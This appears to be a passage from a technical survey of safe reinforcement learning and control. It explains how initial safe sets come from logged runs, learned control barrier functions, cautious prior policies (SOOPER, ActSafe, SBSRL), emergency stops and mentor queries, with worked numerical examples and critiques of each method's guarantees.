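The simplest way to obtain an initial safe set is to record a run that ended safely. Suppose an operator drives a cart to a stop and logs every state and action. In a *deterministic* system, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a cart that starts in any logged state can repeat the logged actions from there, stop and stay at rest. Every logged state therefore has an action that leads to another logged state, which makes the logged states a control invariant set. If the run never broke the constraint, they are also a safe set, found without knowing the dynamics.

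### Faster runs from slow ones

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, use such logs for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state. They assume that the designers know the dynamics and the constraints, and they guarantee safety at every step. Their *sampled safe set* contains all the states logged so far during runs that reached the goal, where the system can rest. The controller uses model predictive control with the sampled safe set as its terminal set, so each plan must end in a logged state. It chooses the plan that minimizes the sum of the plan's own cost and the lowest recorded cost of finishing the task from the plan's final state.

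For example, suppose a cart must travel 12 metres and stop just short of a wall. Each second it can change its speed by up to 1 m/s, and it moves at the new speed for that second. In the first run, an operator drives at 1 m/s and takes 13 seconds, including one to stop. The controller then plans four seconds ahead. Its first plan uses speeds of 1, 2, 2 and 1 m/s, which takes the cart to the 6-metre mark at 1 m/s, a state logged in the first run. The controller carries out the first second of this plan and then plans again. The cart reaches 3 m/s, three times the highest logged speed, and finishes in 7 seconds, the shortest possible time. It stays safe throughout because every plan slows it to a logged state.

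The controller can always find a plan. At the start of a run, it can copy the first steps of an earlier run. After that, it can extend its current plan with the action logged at the plan's final state, so the logged action takes the place of the terminal policy. A similar argument shows that each run performs at least as well as the one before it.

The method needs one successful run to start. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest getting this run by following a path at very low speed. The method also needs an exact model, because its proof assumes that the next state is the one the controller planned. Since the logged states are separate points, the controller must search for a plan that lands exactly on one of them, which is computationally hard even for linear systems.

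### What noise does to a recorded run

With random noise, a machine that repeats a run's actions no longer repeats the run. Take the unstable machine from the section on approximate models, with noise in place of the model error:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le 0.1$$

The noise at each step can differ by up to 0.2 between the new run and the logged run, and under fixed actions the effect of these differences on the machine's position grows. After ten steps, the machine could be more than 22 units from its logged position.

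A controller that reacts to the current position avoids this. With $u = -x$, a machine that starts at 2 is between 0.9 and 1.1 after one step and between 0.35 and 0.65 after two, and it eventually stays within 0.2 of the equilibrium. These ranges are its *robust reachable sets*, which contain every position the noise could lead to. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) builds the safe set from such ranges rather than a single run. One log gives only one point from each range. More runs fill in the ranges, but the extremes appear only if the noise is close to its limit at every step, so a set estimated from logs will usually be slightly too small to be invariant.

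The same paper proves that, in a linear system, the *convex hull* of these sets is also invariant. The convex hull adds every point between any two points in the set. In the example, it is the range from −0.2 to 2, and the machine moves from anywhere in that range to between −0.2 and 1.1. The hull is invariant because, from the state halfway between two safe states, the average of their actions leads to the average of their next states. The constraint set must also be convex, or the hull could include unsafe states. For example, if one logged car passed to the left of a stack of tyres and another passed to the right, the hull would include a state in which the car hits the tyres.

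*Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) also describes a change in planning as necessary for its guarantee. Each plan consists of feedback policies, which can differ from step to step, instead of fixed actions.

### Control barrier functions

Logged runs of a nonlinear system are thin lines through the state space, and an agent that explores will soon leave them. A *control barrier function* $h$ can certify the region around them. It is at least zero in the safe set and negative just outside, and in every state some action must prevent it from falling too fast. For dynamics $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, the condition is

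$$\max_u \; \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the best available action. The function $\alpha$ is increasing and $\alpha(0) = 0$, so $h$ may fall quickly deep inside the set but not at all on the edge. This is the continuous-time version of the condition used by Wu and colleagues, which the previous section described.

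For the car with a braking rate of 5 m/s², let $h = 10d - v^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. If the car brakes at rate $b$, then $h$ changes at a rate of $-10v + 2vb$, which is zero under full braking. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition allows any braking rate of at least

$$b \ge 5 - \frac{h}{2v}$$

At 10 metres, a car travelling at 8 m/s must brake at 2.75 m/s² or more. At 5 m/s, it may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, it is on the edge of the set and must brake fully. A *safety filter* is a shield, like the one in the previous section. It replaces any proposed action that breaks this inequality with the nearest one that satisfies it.

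Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. For this car, the formula for stopping distance provides one, but most robots have no such formula.

### Fitting a barrier to an expert's data

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) fits a barrier function $h$ to an expert's recorded states and actions. The method assumes that the dynamics and the constraint set are known. It uses the expert's data only to find a safe set and show that each state in it has a safe action.

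The method draws a small ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every recorded state. Together these balls must lie inside the constraint set. It then surrounds them with a thin layer and places samples throughout that layer. The expert does not need to visit the layer, and its states may be perfectly safe. The method treats them as unsafe so that the safe set cannot extend beyond the data. The function $h$ must meet three conditions:

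- At the recorded states, $h$ is at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. States close to the layer are exempt, which gives $h$ room to fall gradually.
- At the samples in the layer, $h$ is at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$.
- At every recorded state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition with a margin of $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$.

These conditions cover finitely many points. To extend them to all the states in between, the proof uses Lipschitz constants. If $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$ and $L_q$ that of the barrier condition with the expert's action held fixed, the recorded states must be close enough together that

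$$\epsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}}{L_h} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{dyn}}}{L_q}$$

Similarly, every state in the layer must be less than $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L_h$ from a sample there. Together, these conditions deterministically guarantee that $h$ is a valid barrier function and that its safe set lies inside the constraint set.

Robey and colleagues checked the conditions in a test with two state variables, both required to stay at or below 1. The expert circled the origin at radii of about 0.27 to 0.33, and other runs led into this band from both sides. The spacing $\epsilon$ was 0.017 and $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ was 0.01, so $L_q$ could be at most 0.6. All three conditions held at every sample, but this is strong evidence rather than a complete proof. The check used the slope at each sample as the Lipschitz constant of the ball around it, and the slope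 may be steeper elsewhere in the ball.

The resulting safe set was a ring with an inner radius of 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.40. It excludes the origin, although the system can rest there forever without breaking the constraint. The expert never went there, so the method counted it as unsafe. Robey and colleagues' remedy is to count such a hole as safe if every path from it to a constraint violation passes through the certified ring, because the controller can keep the system inside once it reaches the ring.

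The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for the grids in earlier sections. Demonstrations help by concentrating on the part of the space that the task uses, but the growth is still exponential.

The second test had six state variables, the positions and headings of two aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One set of demonstrations came from a controller with a known barrier function and another from people playing a web game. A neural network represented $h$, and its training penalised violations of the three conditions without ruling them out. The aircraft started face to face on a collision course, and both learned functions steered them apart from every starting position tested, though this does not certify safety. The unsafe samples came from states in which the aircraft were less than 0.55 units apart, so the designers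 used prior knowledge of where the danger was.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption of exactly known dynamics. The designers supply a model $\hat F + \hat G u$ and bounds $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_G$ on the errors of its two parts. A camera or other sensor may also misjudge the state by up to $\Delta_X$. The barrier condition then needs enough slack to cover the worst combination of errors:

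$$\nabla h \cdot (\hat F + \hat G u) + \alpha(h) \ge \|\nabla h\|\,(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\|u\|) + C\,\Delta_X$$

where $C$ limits how much an error in the state can change the other terms. If the car's brakes may be 1 m/s² weaker than the model predicts, $h = 10d - v^2$ fails this test on the edge of the set, but $8d - v^2$ passes. The guarantee again holds at every step and for every plausible model, provided the error bounds are right and the data dense enough.

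Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, using demonstrations from a conventional controller that knew the car's exact state. Sampling a layer around the data is difficult in general, so they looked for the edge of the data instead. For each recorded state, they counted how many other states had it among their 200 nearest neighbours. States at the edge have low counts. Lindemann and colleagues therefore deliberately labelled the 40 per cent of states with the lowest counts "unsafe", although these states were safe.

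In the version with exact knowledge of the state, one run ended in a collision on a course outside the training data. A second version, which used a camera to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre, fell further behind the expert's performance. The collision does not contradict the theorem, because the designers had estimated the error bounds and, according to the paper, a trained network may not satisfy all the conditions in practice. The collision does show that an uncertified barrier function can fail outside its training data.

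### Logs from a trusted controller

A company that already runs a machine under a slow but reliable controller has plenty of safe data. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) starts from such data. The constraints are known but the dynamics are not, and safety should hold at every step.

Their algorithm trains five neural networks on the log to predict the next state and its uncertainty. When the learning agent proposes an action, the algorithm searches for the closest action that begins a safe plan. For each plan, every network predicts a *tube*, a series of ellipsoids meant to contain the machine's future states. The plan counts as safe if all five tubes stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set. If the search finds no safe plan, the machine continues with the last one found.

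Safety here requires more than the log. Gronauer and colleagues assume a backup policy that keeps the machine within the constraints from anywhere in a safe set. Every run must start in this set, the terminal set must lie inside it, and the tubes must contain the machine's actual path. Then, as in the usual terminal-set argument, the machine always has a plan that ends where the backup policy can take over.

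In practice nobody knows the safe set, so the algorithm estimates it. The first terminal set is the convex hull of the starting states in the log. Later ones are convex hulls of all the states from which the algorithm found a plan, with a delay of several training rounds. This makes the certification partly circular. If all five networks are wrong about a state in the same way, that state can enter the terminal set, and later plans may end there. The convex hull can also contain states that the machine has never visited. The implementation also departs from the argument when the search fails so often that the old plan runs out. It then relaxes the constraints into penalties, whereas the argument relies on the backup policy.

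The researchers simulated a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-link arm and a drone. Each log had 8,000 samples, or less than three minutes of operation at 50 samples a second. The pendulum did not need a backup controller, because its motor was too weak for random actions to swing it above the horizontal. The algorithm broke the constraints much less often than most of the five other methods tested, though one did about as well on the drone.

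Even with a log of safe operation, adding a physical model with parameters 20 per cent off reduced the violations by roughly another factor of ten, to zero for the pendulum and almost zero for the drone. The pole was harder because it balances at an unstable point, and a slightly larger safe set soon includes states from which the controller cannot yet recover. The search failed in at most 2 per cent of steps in most runs, but in about 39 per cent in the worst run with the arm.

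Speed is another obstacle. With five networks and a five-step plan, one search took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds for the pendulum. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds to choose each action.

### Where does danger begin?

Safe demonstrations show some of the safe states but don't reveal where the unsafe ones begin. If a driver always stops two metres from a line, the log is the same whether the line marks a cliff or a parking space. Without further assumptions, the data are equally consistent with a large safe set and a small one. Two of the comparison methods in the tests by Gronauer and colleagues dealt with this by training on data with deliberate violations, which a designer of a real robot wants to avoid.

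Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, get more information from safe data by asking what the expert avoided. Here the constraint is unknown, but the designers know the dynamics. They also have a *reference controller*, which heads for the goal without regard to safety. If it would drive straight across a room and the expert always goes round the middle, there is probably something in the middle. In the version they used for most of their experiments, the algorithm works as follows:

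1. Simulate the reference controller, but block actions that lead to states classified as unsafe so far. At first there are none.
2. Train a classifier to tell the simulated states from the expert's, and treat states typical of the simulation as unsafe.
3. Repeat these two steps for a set number of rounds.
4. Simulate the reference controller without blocking, label the states with the classifier, and fit a barrier function to them.

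The next table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision, then the share that reached the goal. The last column uses the true safety labels.

| | Lindemann and colleagues | Yang and Sibai | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% / 10% | 0% / 81% | 0% / 86% |
| Pendulum | 5% / 95% | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 69% / 6% | 2% / 98% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
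| Drone | 75% / 0% | 17% / 77% | 1.5% / 98% |

Yang and Sibai ran this comparison themselves, and a rival method may do better when its own designers tune it. But they also identified a cause of the difference. With the pendulum, the search for the edge of the data mislabelled states near the upright goal position as unsafe. A slower version of their own algorithm, which refits the barrier function in every round, lowered the drone's collision rate to 9 per cent, but none of these networks comes with a guarantee.

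Inferring danger from avoidance can make the safe set too small or too large. An expert who goes round a puddle to keep the robot clean teaches the classifier that puddles are dangerous, which only makes the safe set smaller. A hazard that neither the expert nor the reference controller approaches is more serious, because the classifier has no data about it and has to extrapolate. The results also depend heavily on the classifier's threshold. Yang and Sibai suggest choosing it by testing several values, but counting the collisions in those tests requires knowing what counts as a collision.

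Robey and colleagues advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from unsafe states, because such actions make the barrier condition easier to satisfy. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane provides no examples of steering back from its edge. To record some, the driver has to go near the edge on purpose, and the designers must rely on the driver's skill to make that safe.

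## Can a cautious policy, an emergency stop or a helper replace the set?

A cautious policy can replace an explicit list of safe states, because the states from which the policy works form a safe set. Suppose a rover has a slow, careful program for driving home. The rover can safely try something new anywhere the program could still get it home, provided it switches back in time. The designers do not have to map this region in advance, but the rover must be able to estimate how well the program would do from its current position.

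An emergency stop or a human helper can do the same job as the cautious policy. All three still require some prior knowledge, because somebody has to know that each one will work.

### The safe set behind a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues measure how well their cautious policy, the safe policy prior $\hat\pi$, would do from a state $s$ by its pessimistic cost:

$$\bar V(s) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

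Here $f$ is the plausible model that makes the expected cost highest, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\hat\pi$. With a budget of $d$, the implicit safe set contains every state where $\bar V(s) \le d$.

Once the agent has used part of its budget, fewer states qualify. Suppose the budget is 10 and the prior could use up to 6 of it from some state. That state is safe for a rover that has used 3, but not for one that has used 5. The implicit set therefore consists of pairs, each a state and a remaining budget.

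New data can only remove plausible models, so $\bar V(s)$ can only fall and the set can only grow. The agent only has to calculate the value at its current state, not the set's boundary, so the approach works for systems far too large for a grid.

### How SOOPER works

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, treats the dynamics as unknown and limits the expected cost of each episode. It works as follows:

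1. The designers supply the prior and the first set of plausible models.
2. During an episode, an exploring policy proposes an action. SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action once and following the prior from then on.
3. SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost so far. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.
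4. After the episode, SOOPER updates its model with the new data and trains a new exploring policy in simulation.

The test in the third step is

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $Q$ is the pessimistic estimate of the future cost. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has spent 4. If the discounted future cost is 5, the total is 9 and the new action runs. If it is 7, the total is 11 and the prior takes over.

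Finding the worst plausible model is intractable, so SOOPER simulates only its average model and adds a penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ to the cost of every step, where $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty. The proof requires

$$\lambda = \bar C\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest possible cost of a step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the confidence intervals and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This can be very large. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, seven state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 7 to the estimated cost of a step, so two such steps would use up a budget of 10. Wendl and colleagues instead tried several values of $\lambda$ on one task, balancing a pole on a cart. Larger values kept the agent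 within its limit consistently, and smaller ones gave a higher reward.

The exploring policy learns in a simulation that ends as soon as the prior would take over. The policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. If the prior would earn 20 and a faster safe route would earn 50, triggering the switch loses the policy 30, so it learns to find routes that avoid the switch. The policy also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. In tests, the agent needed the prior less often as it learned. Without the early endings, it continued to incur high costs.

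### What the safety theorem covers

Under SOOPER's theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. The prior policy must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and the true dynamics must stay among the plausible models throughout.

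A second theorem limits the total reward lost over $N$ episodes to roughly $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. The limit on the average loss per episode tends to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. Very smooth dynamics meet this condition, but rougher ones may not.

A limit on expected cost still allows failures. Suppose the rover has a budget of 10, has spent 4, and is driving along the edge of a mud field. The prior's route home would cost another 4. Each step along the edge has a 10 per cent chance of sending the rover into the mud, from which the route home would cost 14. The expected future cost of one more step is $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 14 = 5$. With the 4 already spent, the total is 9, so SOOPER allows the step. But one time in ten, the rover slides in and its total cost is 18.

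If the rover keeps driving along the edge, even its average cost can exceed the budget. After each step without sliding in, the rover is in the same position as before and passes the test again. After three steps, it has a 27 per cent chance of having slid in, and its expected total cost is $0.729 \times 8 + 0.271 \times 18 = 10.7$. This happens even if the model is perfect. The example ignores discounting, which would change the figures only slightly.

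The proof doesn't cover this case because it averages the good and bad outcomes of each step, so the low cost of the good outcomes offsets the high cost of the bad ones. But after a good outcome the agent can take another risk, which uses up the reduction in cost that the proof relied on. A stricter rule would fix this by deducting 1 from the budget for each step along the edge, whatever the outcome, because each step raises the expected cost by 1, from 8 to 9. The rover would then have to stop after one step.

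### Where the prior comes from

A simulator is the most common source. The designers also need the bound $u$ on its error, introduced in the first section. Even a small error per step can become large. For a race car that makes 60 decisions a second, an error of one centimetre per step can add up to 60 centimetres in a second, even if the dynamics do not amplify it.

Wendl and colleagues trained the priors for their simulated tests with a method called SPiDR. It runs many copies of the simulator with different physical parameters, such as pole length or motor strength, and adds to the cost wherever the copies predict different next states. The resulting policy avoids situations where the unknown parameters matter most. Training with SPiDR does not prove that the policy is safe under every plausible model. The real parameters may also lie outside the chosen ranges, or the real machine may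 differ in a way that no parameter describes, such as a delay in its steering.

Recorded data are the other source. For a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior on two million recorded transitions and penalized it for going where the data were sparse. For a real race car, they used 25,000 transitions, or about ten minutes of driving. They collected these by running the simulator-trained prior on the car, so this prior still depended on an earlier safe policy.

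The designers can check a prior by running it. Suppose the cost of a run is at most 100. If the prior completes 128 independent runs with zero cost, the formula from the section on sampled transitions gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 2.3 per cent of runs have any cost, so the expected cost is at most 2.3, which is within a budget of 10. But even the first run puts the machine at risk, and the runs test the prior only from its usual starting states. SOOPER relies on the model to estimate the prior's expected cost from other states that the exploring policy reaches.

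### SOOPER's test results

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the prior came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. They estimated each policy's expected cost by averaging 128 runs, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other algorithm that stayed within the limit.

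SOOPER also stayed within its limits when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The priors were trained without these errors, and the theorem does not cover them. In another test, three priors with different levels of caution all led to near-optimal policies.

The prior can also help the agent learn its task. In one experiment, a robot had to reach a target half the size of the one its prior was trained on. Agents that learned from scratch had not solved the task after 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior and used simple braking as its backup stayed safe, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER, since braking does not bring the robot closer to the target.

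The hardware test used a small remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the steering and tracking cameras made the task harder. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit and improved on its prior, whether that prior was trained in a simulator or on ten minutes of driving. These results are averages over five seeds, so they support the claim about expected cost but provide little evidence about rare crashes.

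### Two related algorithms

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) and the algorithm Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL; Vignola and colleagues) also start from policies instead of states. Both treat the dynamics as unknown and limit the expected cost of every episode.

| | SOOPER | ActSafe | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers know at the start | One policy that meets the budget under every initial model | A set of policies that meet the budget on the real system | That some policy meets the budget, with a margin, under every initial model |
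| How the algorithm judges safety | At each step, by the cost of returning to the prior | Before each episode, by the policy's worst plausible cost | Before each episode, by the policy's cost in every sampled model |
| How it explores | Reward plus a bonus for uncertainty | Uncertainty first, reward later | Reward, but every policy must provide enough information |

#### ActSafe

ActSafe's theoretical version expands its set of safe policies the way SafeOpt expands a set of safe settings. It adds a policy if a known safe policy's worst plausible cost, plus a distance between the two policies, is at most $d$. The distance accounts for differences in the costs of the two policies' actions and in the states those actions lead to.

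This rule permits only tiny changes to the known policy. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a cost of at most 1. The Lipschitz constants are 1, the noise is 0.1, the budget is 10 and the known policy's worst plausible cost is 5. If the new policy's actions differ from the known policy's by $x$ at every step, the distance between the policies is about $100{,}000x$, so $x$ can be at most 0.00005.

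As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement. Their practical version accepts any policy whose cost is within the budget under every plausible model, and estimates the worst case with an uncertainty penalty like SOOPER's. For the first few episodes it chooses the policies that reveal the most about the dynamics, then it maximises reward.

The theorem guarantees that ActSafe meets the cost limit in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also guarantees a near-optimal policy among those reachable from the starting set, but the number of episodes needed grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For 100-step episodes, two state variables, noise of 0.1 and one round of expansion, with the accuracy and all other scales set to 1, the formula gives about 29 trillion episodes, even if two other model-dependent factors are also only 1.

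In the tests with Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored for ten episodes and incurred no cost while learning to control a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that relied on only the average model did incur costs, so allowing for uncertainty made a difference. ActSafe's caution somewhat lowered its final reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and had no safe starting policies. They first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without directly penalising unsafe behaviour, which they compare to a supervised trial period on a real machine. These steps provided less than 5 per cent of all the data, and afterwards ActSafe violated its limits much less than the other algorithms. But a robot that must never fail could not go through such a period unless its supervisors had some other way to keep it safe.

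#### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

SBSRL replaces the search for the worst plausible model with $M$ random samples of the dynamics, drawn from a Gaussian process. A policy must meet the tightened budget $d - \Delta_\zeta$ in every sample, as described in the section on connected safe states. When new data arrive, the algorithm adjusts each sample to stay within the current confidence intervals.

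This works if at least one sample is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. A policy's cost on the real system can then exceed its cost in that sample by at most

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the noise. The algorithm does not need to know which sample is the close one, because it checks them all. Unlike the scenario methods in the section on sampled transitions, it does not assume that the true dynamics come from the same distribution as the samples. They only have to satisfy the complexity bound.

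Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, worked out how many samples this takes. Vignola and colleagues adapt the result to

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\right)}$$

Here $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the chance that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of its mean everywhere. The true dynamics may differ from the mean, and $B$ bounds that difference, so the formula multiplies the chance by $e^{-B^2/2}$. All the state variables must be close at once, which multiplies the exponent by $d_x$.

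Suppose there are two state variables, $B$ is 3 and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is 1 per cent. One sample then has about a 1 in 81 million chance of being close enough, so 95 per cent confidence requires about 240 million samples. With seven state variables, as for the race car, it requires about $10^{28}$ samples.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the tightened budget must still leave room for the policy that the designers know to exist. If that policy stays 5 under the budget over a 100-step episode, with two state variables, costs of at most 1 per step and noise of 0.1, then $\zeta$ must be below about 0.00004. A random function is very unlikely to stay that close to its mean. With three inputs and the Matérn kernel from the section on approximate models, Prajapat and colleagues' bound on $\phi$ more than doubles each time $\zeta$ is halved. In the example with 240 million samples, such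 an increase would multiply the number required by about 150,000.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes, and for larger systems they used five neural networks. They describe the theoretical number of samples as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer were enough in practice. With 30 samples, SBSRL met its limits on the pendulum and the cart in all five runs. In these main tests, they drew a new random prediction at every step, which the theory does not cover. One of the three sampling methods they compared exceeded the cart's limit, by 0.006 on average against a budget of 1.5. The theorems do not apply to the version with neural networks.

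They also tested that version on a real, toy-sized race car. It started with 25,000 transitions from a safe but slow policy and then learned for 75 episodes, with three random seeds. The safety constraint set a limit of 15 on the energy the car lost in collisions, which allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the limit. "Safe" here meant not hitting the tyres hard, which is reasonable for a car this small but would not be for one driving among people.

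### An emergency stop in every state

If someone can stop the agent at any moment and return it to the start, the agent does not need to plan a way back. MASE, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, relies on such a stop. In its setting, the safety function $g(s,a)$ is unknown and must stay at or below a threshold $b_h$ at every step $h$, not just on average. The agent does not need to know the dynamics to stay safe, because the stop works in any state it reaches.

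MASE assumes that the error of its safety estimate $\mu(s,a)$ is at most $\Gamma(s,a)$ for all states and actions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It permits only actions for which $\mu + \Gamma$ is at most the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An action with an estimate of $0.2 \pm 0.2$ is permitted, since its value is at most 0.4, but one with an estimate of $0.3 \pm 0.3$ is not, since its value could be as high as 0.6. If no action is permitted in the agent's new state, MASE stops the episode before the agent acts again. As long as the assumptions hold, the agent therefore never breaks the constraint.

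Stops are undesirable, so MASE also trains the agent to avoid them. It penalises the action that led to the stop by $c/\Gamma$, where $c$ is a constant and $\Gamma$ is the smallest uncertainty among the actions in the new state. With $c = 1$, the penalty is 2 if that uncertainty is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.01. Early in training, many stops are false alarms caused by a poor estimate, and their penalties are small because the uncertainty is high. As the estimates improve, MASE recalculates the penalties it has already stored.

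One version of MASE has a proof of near-optimal reward as well as safety. The proof also assumes a safety margin, meaning the best policy stays below the threshold by some fixed amount at every step. In a grid world and in simulated robot tasks, MASE violated no constraints during training and outperformed the algorithms it was compared with.

An emergency stop replaces a safe way back, but the designers still have to know enough about safety to certify at least one action in the starting state. If the agent knows too little for any action to pass the test there, it can only stop, which puts it back in the same state.

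A stop that works in every state is also a very strong assumption. The car that is 10 metres from a wall at 12 m/s cannot brake in time, and only a stop that froze it on the spot would help. Wendl and colleagues criticise the assumption for this reason. The assumption suits a simulator much better than a real car. A real emergency brake is a cautious policy with its own safe set, and the car has to brake before leaving that set.

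Human intervention does not always meet the assumption either. A program that recommends drug doses can refer a difficult case to a doctor, but the doctor cannot return the patient to their condition before the first dose. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that human rescues can be too expensive in dangerous places. An agent there would have to learn its own policy for returning to the start, which the paper leaves to future work.

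SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL also need resets, but only between episodes. Someone can carry the race car back to its starting line once it has stopped, but a rover on Mars would have to drive back, and none of the three methods' guarantees covers that drive.

### A mentor who can be asked

A helper who knows what to do can also take the place of an initial safe set. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, it sees what the mentor would do and does the same. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

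The aim is to make the agent's chance of surviving every round almost as high as the mentor's. This chance is the product of the survival probabilities for each round, so small differences compound. A mentor with a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 days. If the agent adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 per day, its chance is 33 per cent. The total extra risk over all rounds has to tend to zero, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average loss per round to tend to zero.

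Plaut and co-authors assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. They assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. This resembles the Lipschitz conditions in earlier sections, but it concerns the mentor's choices rather than the dynamics.

The first result is that, even with this assumption, if the mentor's policy could be anything, an agent either has to keep asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if every fork a rover meets is unlike all the earlier ones, past answers don't help it choose which way to go.

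The second result is that, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting that has no catastrophes, some algorithm makes both the gap in survival and the share of rounds with questions tend to zero. For example, suppose the mentor turns back whenever a slope is steeper than a fixed angle that the rover does not know. If the mentor drove on at 14 degrees and turned back at 22, the rover needs to ask only about slopes in between. Each answer narrows that range, so the rover asks less and less often.

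A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to Markov decision processes with unknown dynamics and permanent mistakes. The agent needs no resets, and both its total reward shortfall relative to the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps.

Both results compare the agent with the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor would drive into the crater, an agent that learns from it perfectly will do the same. The mentor must also be able to answer before the situation gets worse. An operator on Earth cannot help a rover that is already sliding, because a radio signal from Mars takes at least three minutes to arrive. The rover would have to ask for help while it could still wait safely.

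## How can a certificate fail on the real system?

A certificate can fail on the real system even if its proof is correct, because the proof depends on assumptions that may be false. Four of them recur in the earlier sections: that the designers know how fast an unknown function can change, that they know how complicated it can be, that the model's error bars contain the true values, and that the system does not change after they certify it.

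If the Lipschitz constant is too low, the safe set can include unsafe states, and nothing in the calculation will show the error. A constant that is too high only makes the set smaller.

### Lipschitz constants estimated from data

A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the region, but designers who estimate it from recorded points see only some of the slopes. Without noise, the largest slope they see is never above the true constant and is usually below it.

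Suppose the largest observed slope is 0.8 but the true Lipschitz constant is 1.5. A state whose safety value is 1.2 above the threshold then appears to certify everything within $1.2/0.8 = 1.5$ units, but the true constant justifies only $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$ units. At the edge of the larger region, the safety value could be 1.05 below the threshold. In two dimensions, the larger region has about 3.5 times the area of the justified one, and in six dimensions it has more than 40 times the volume.

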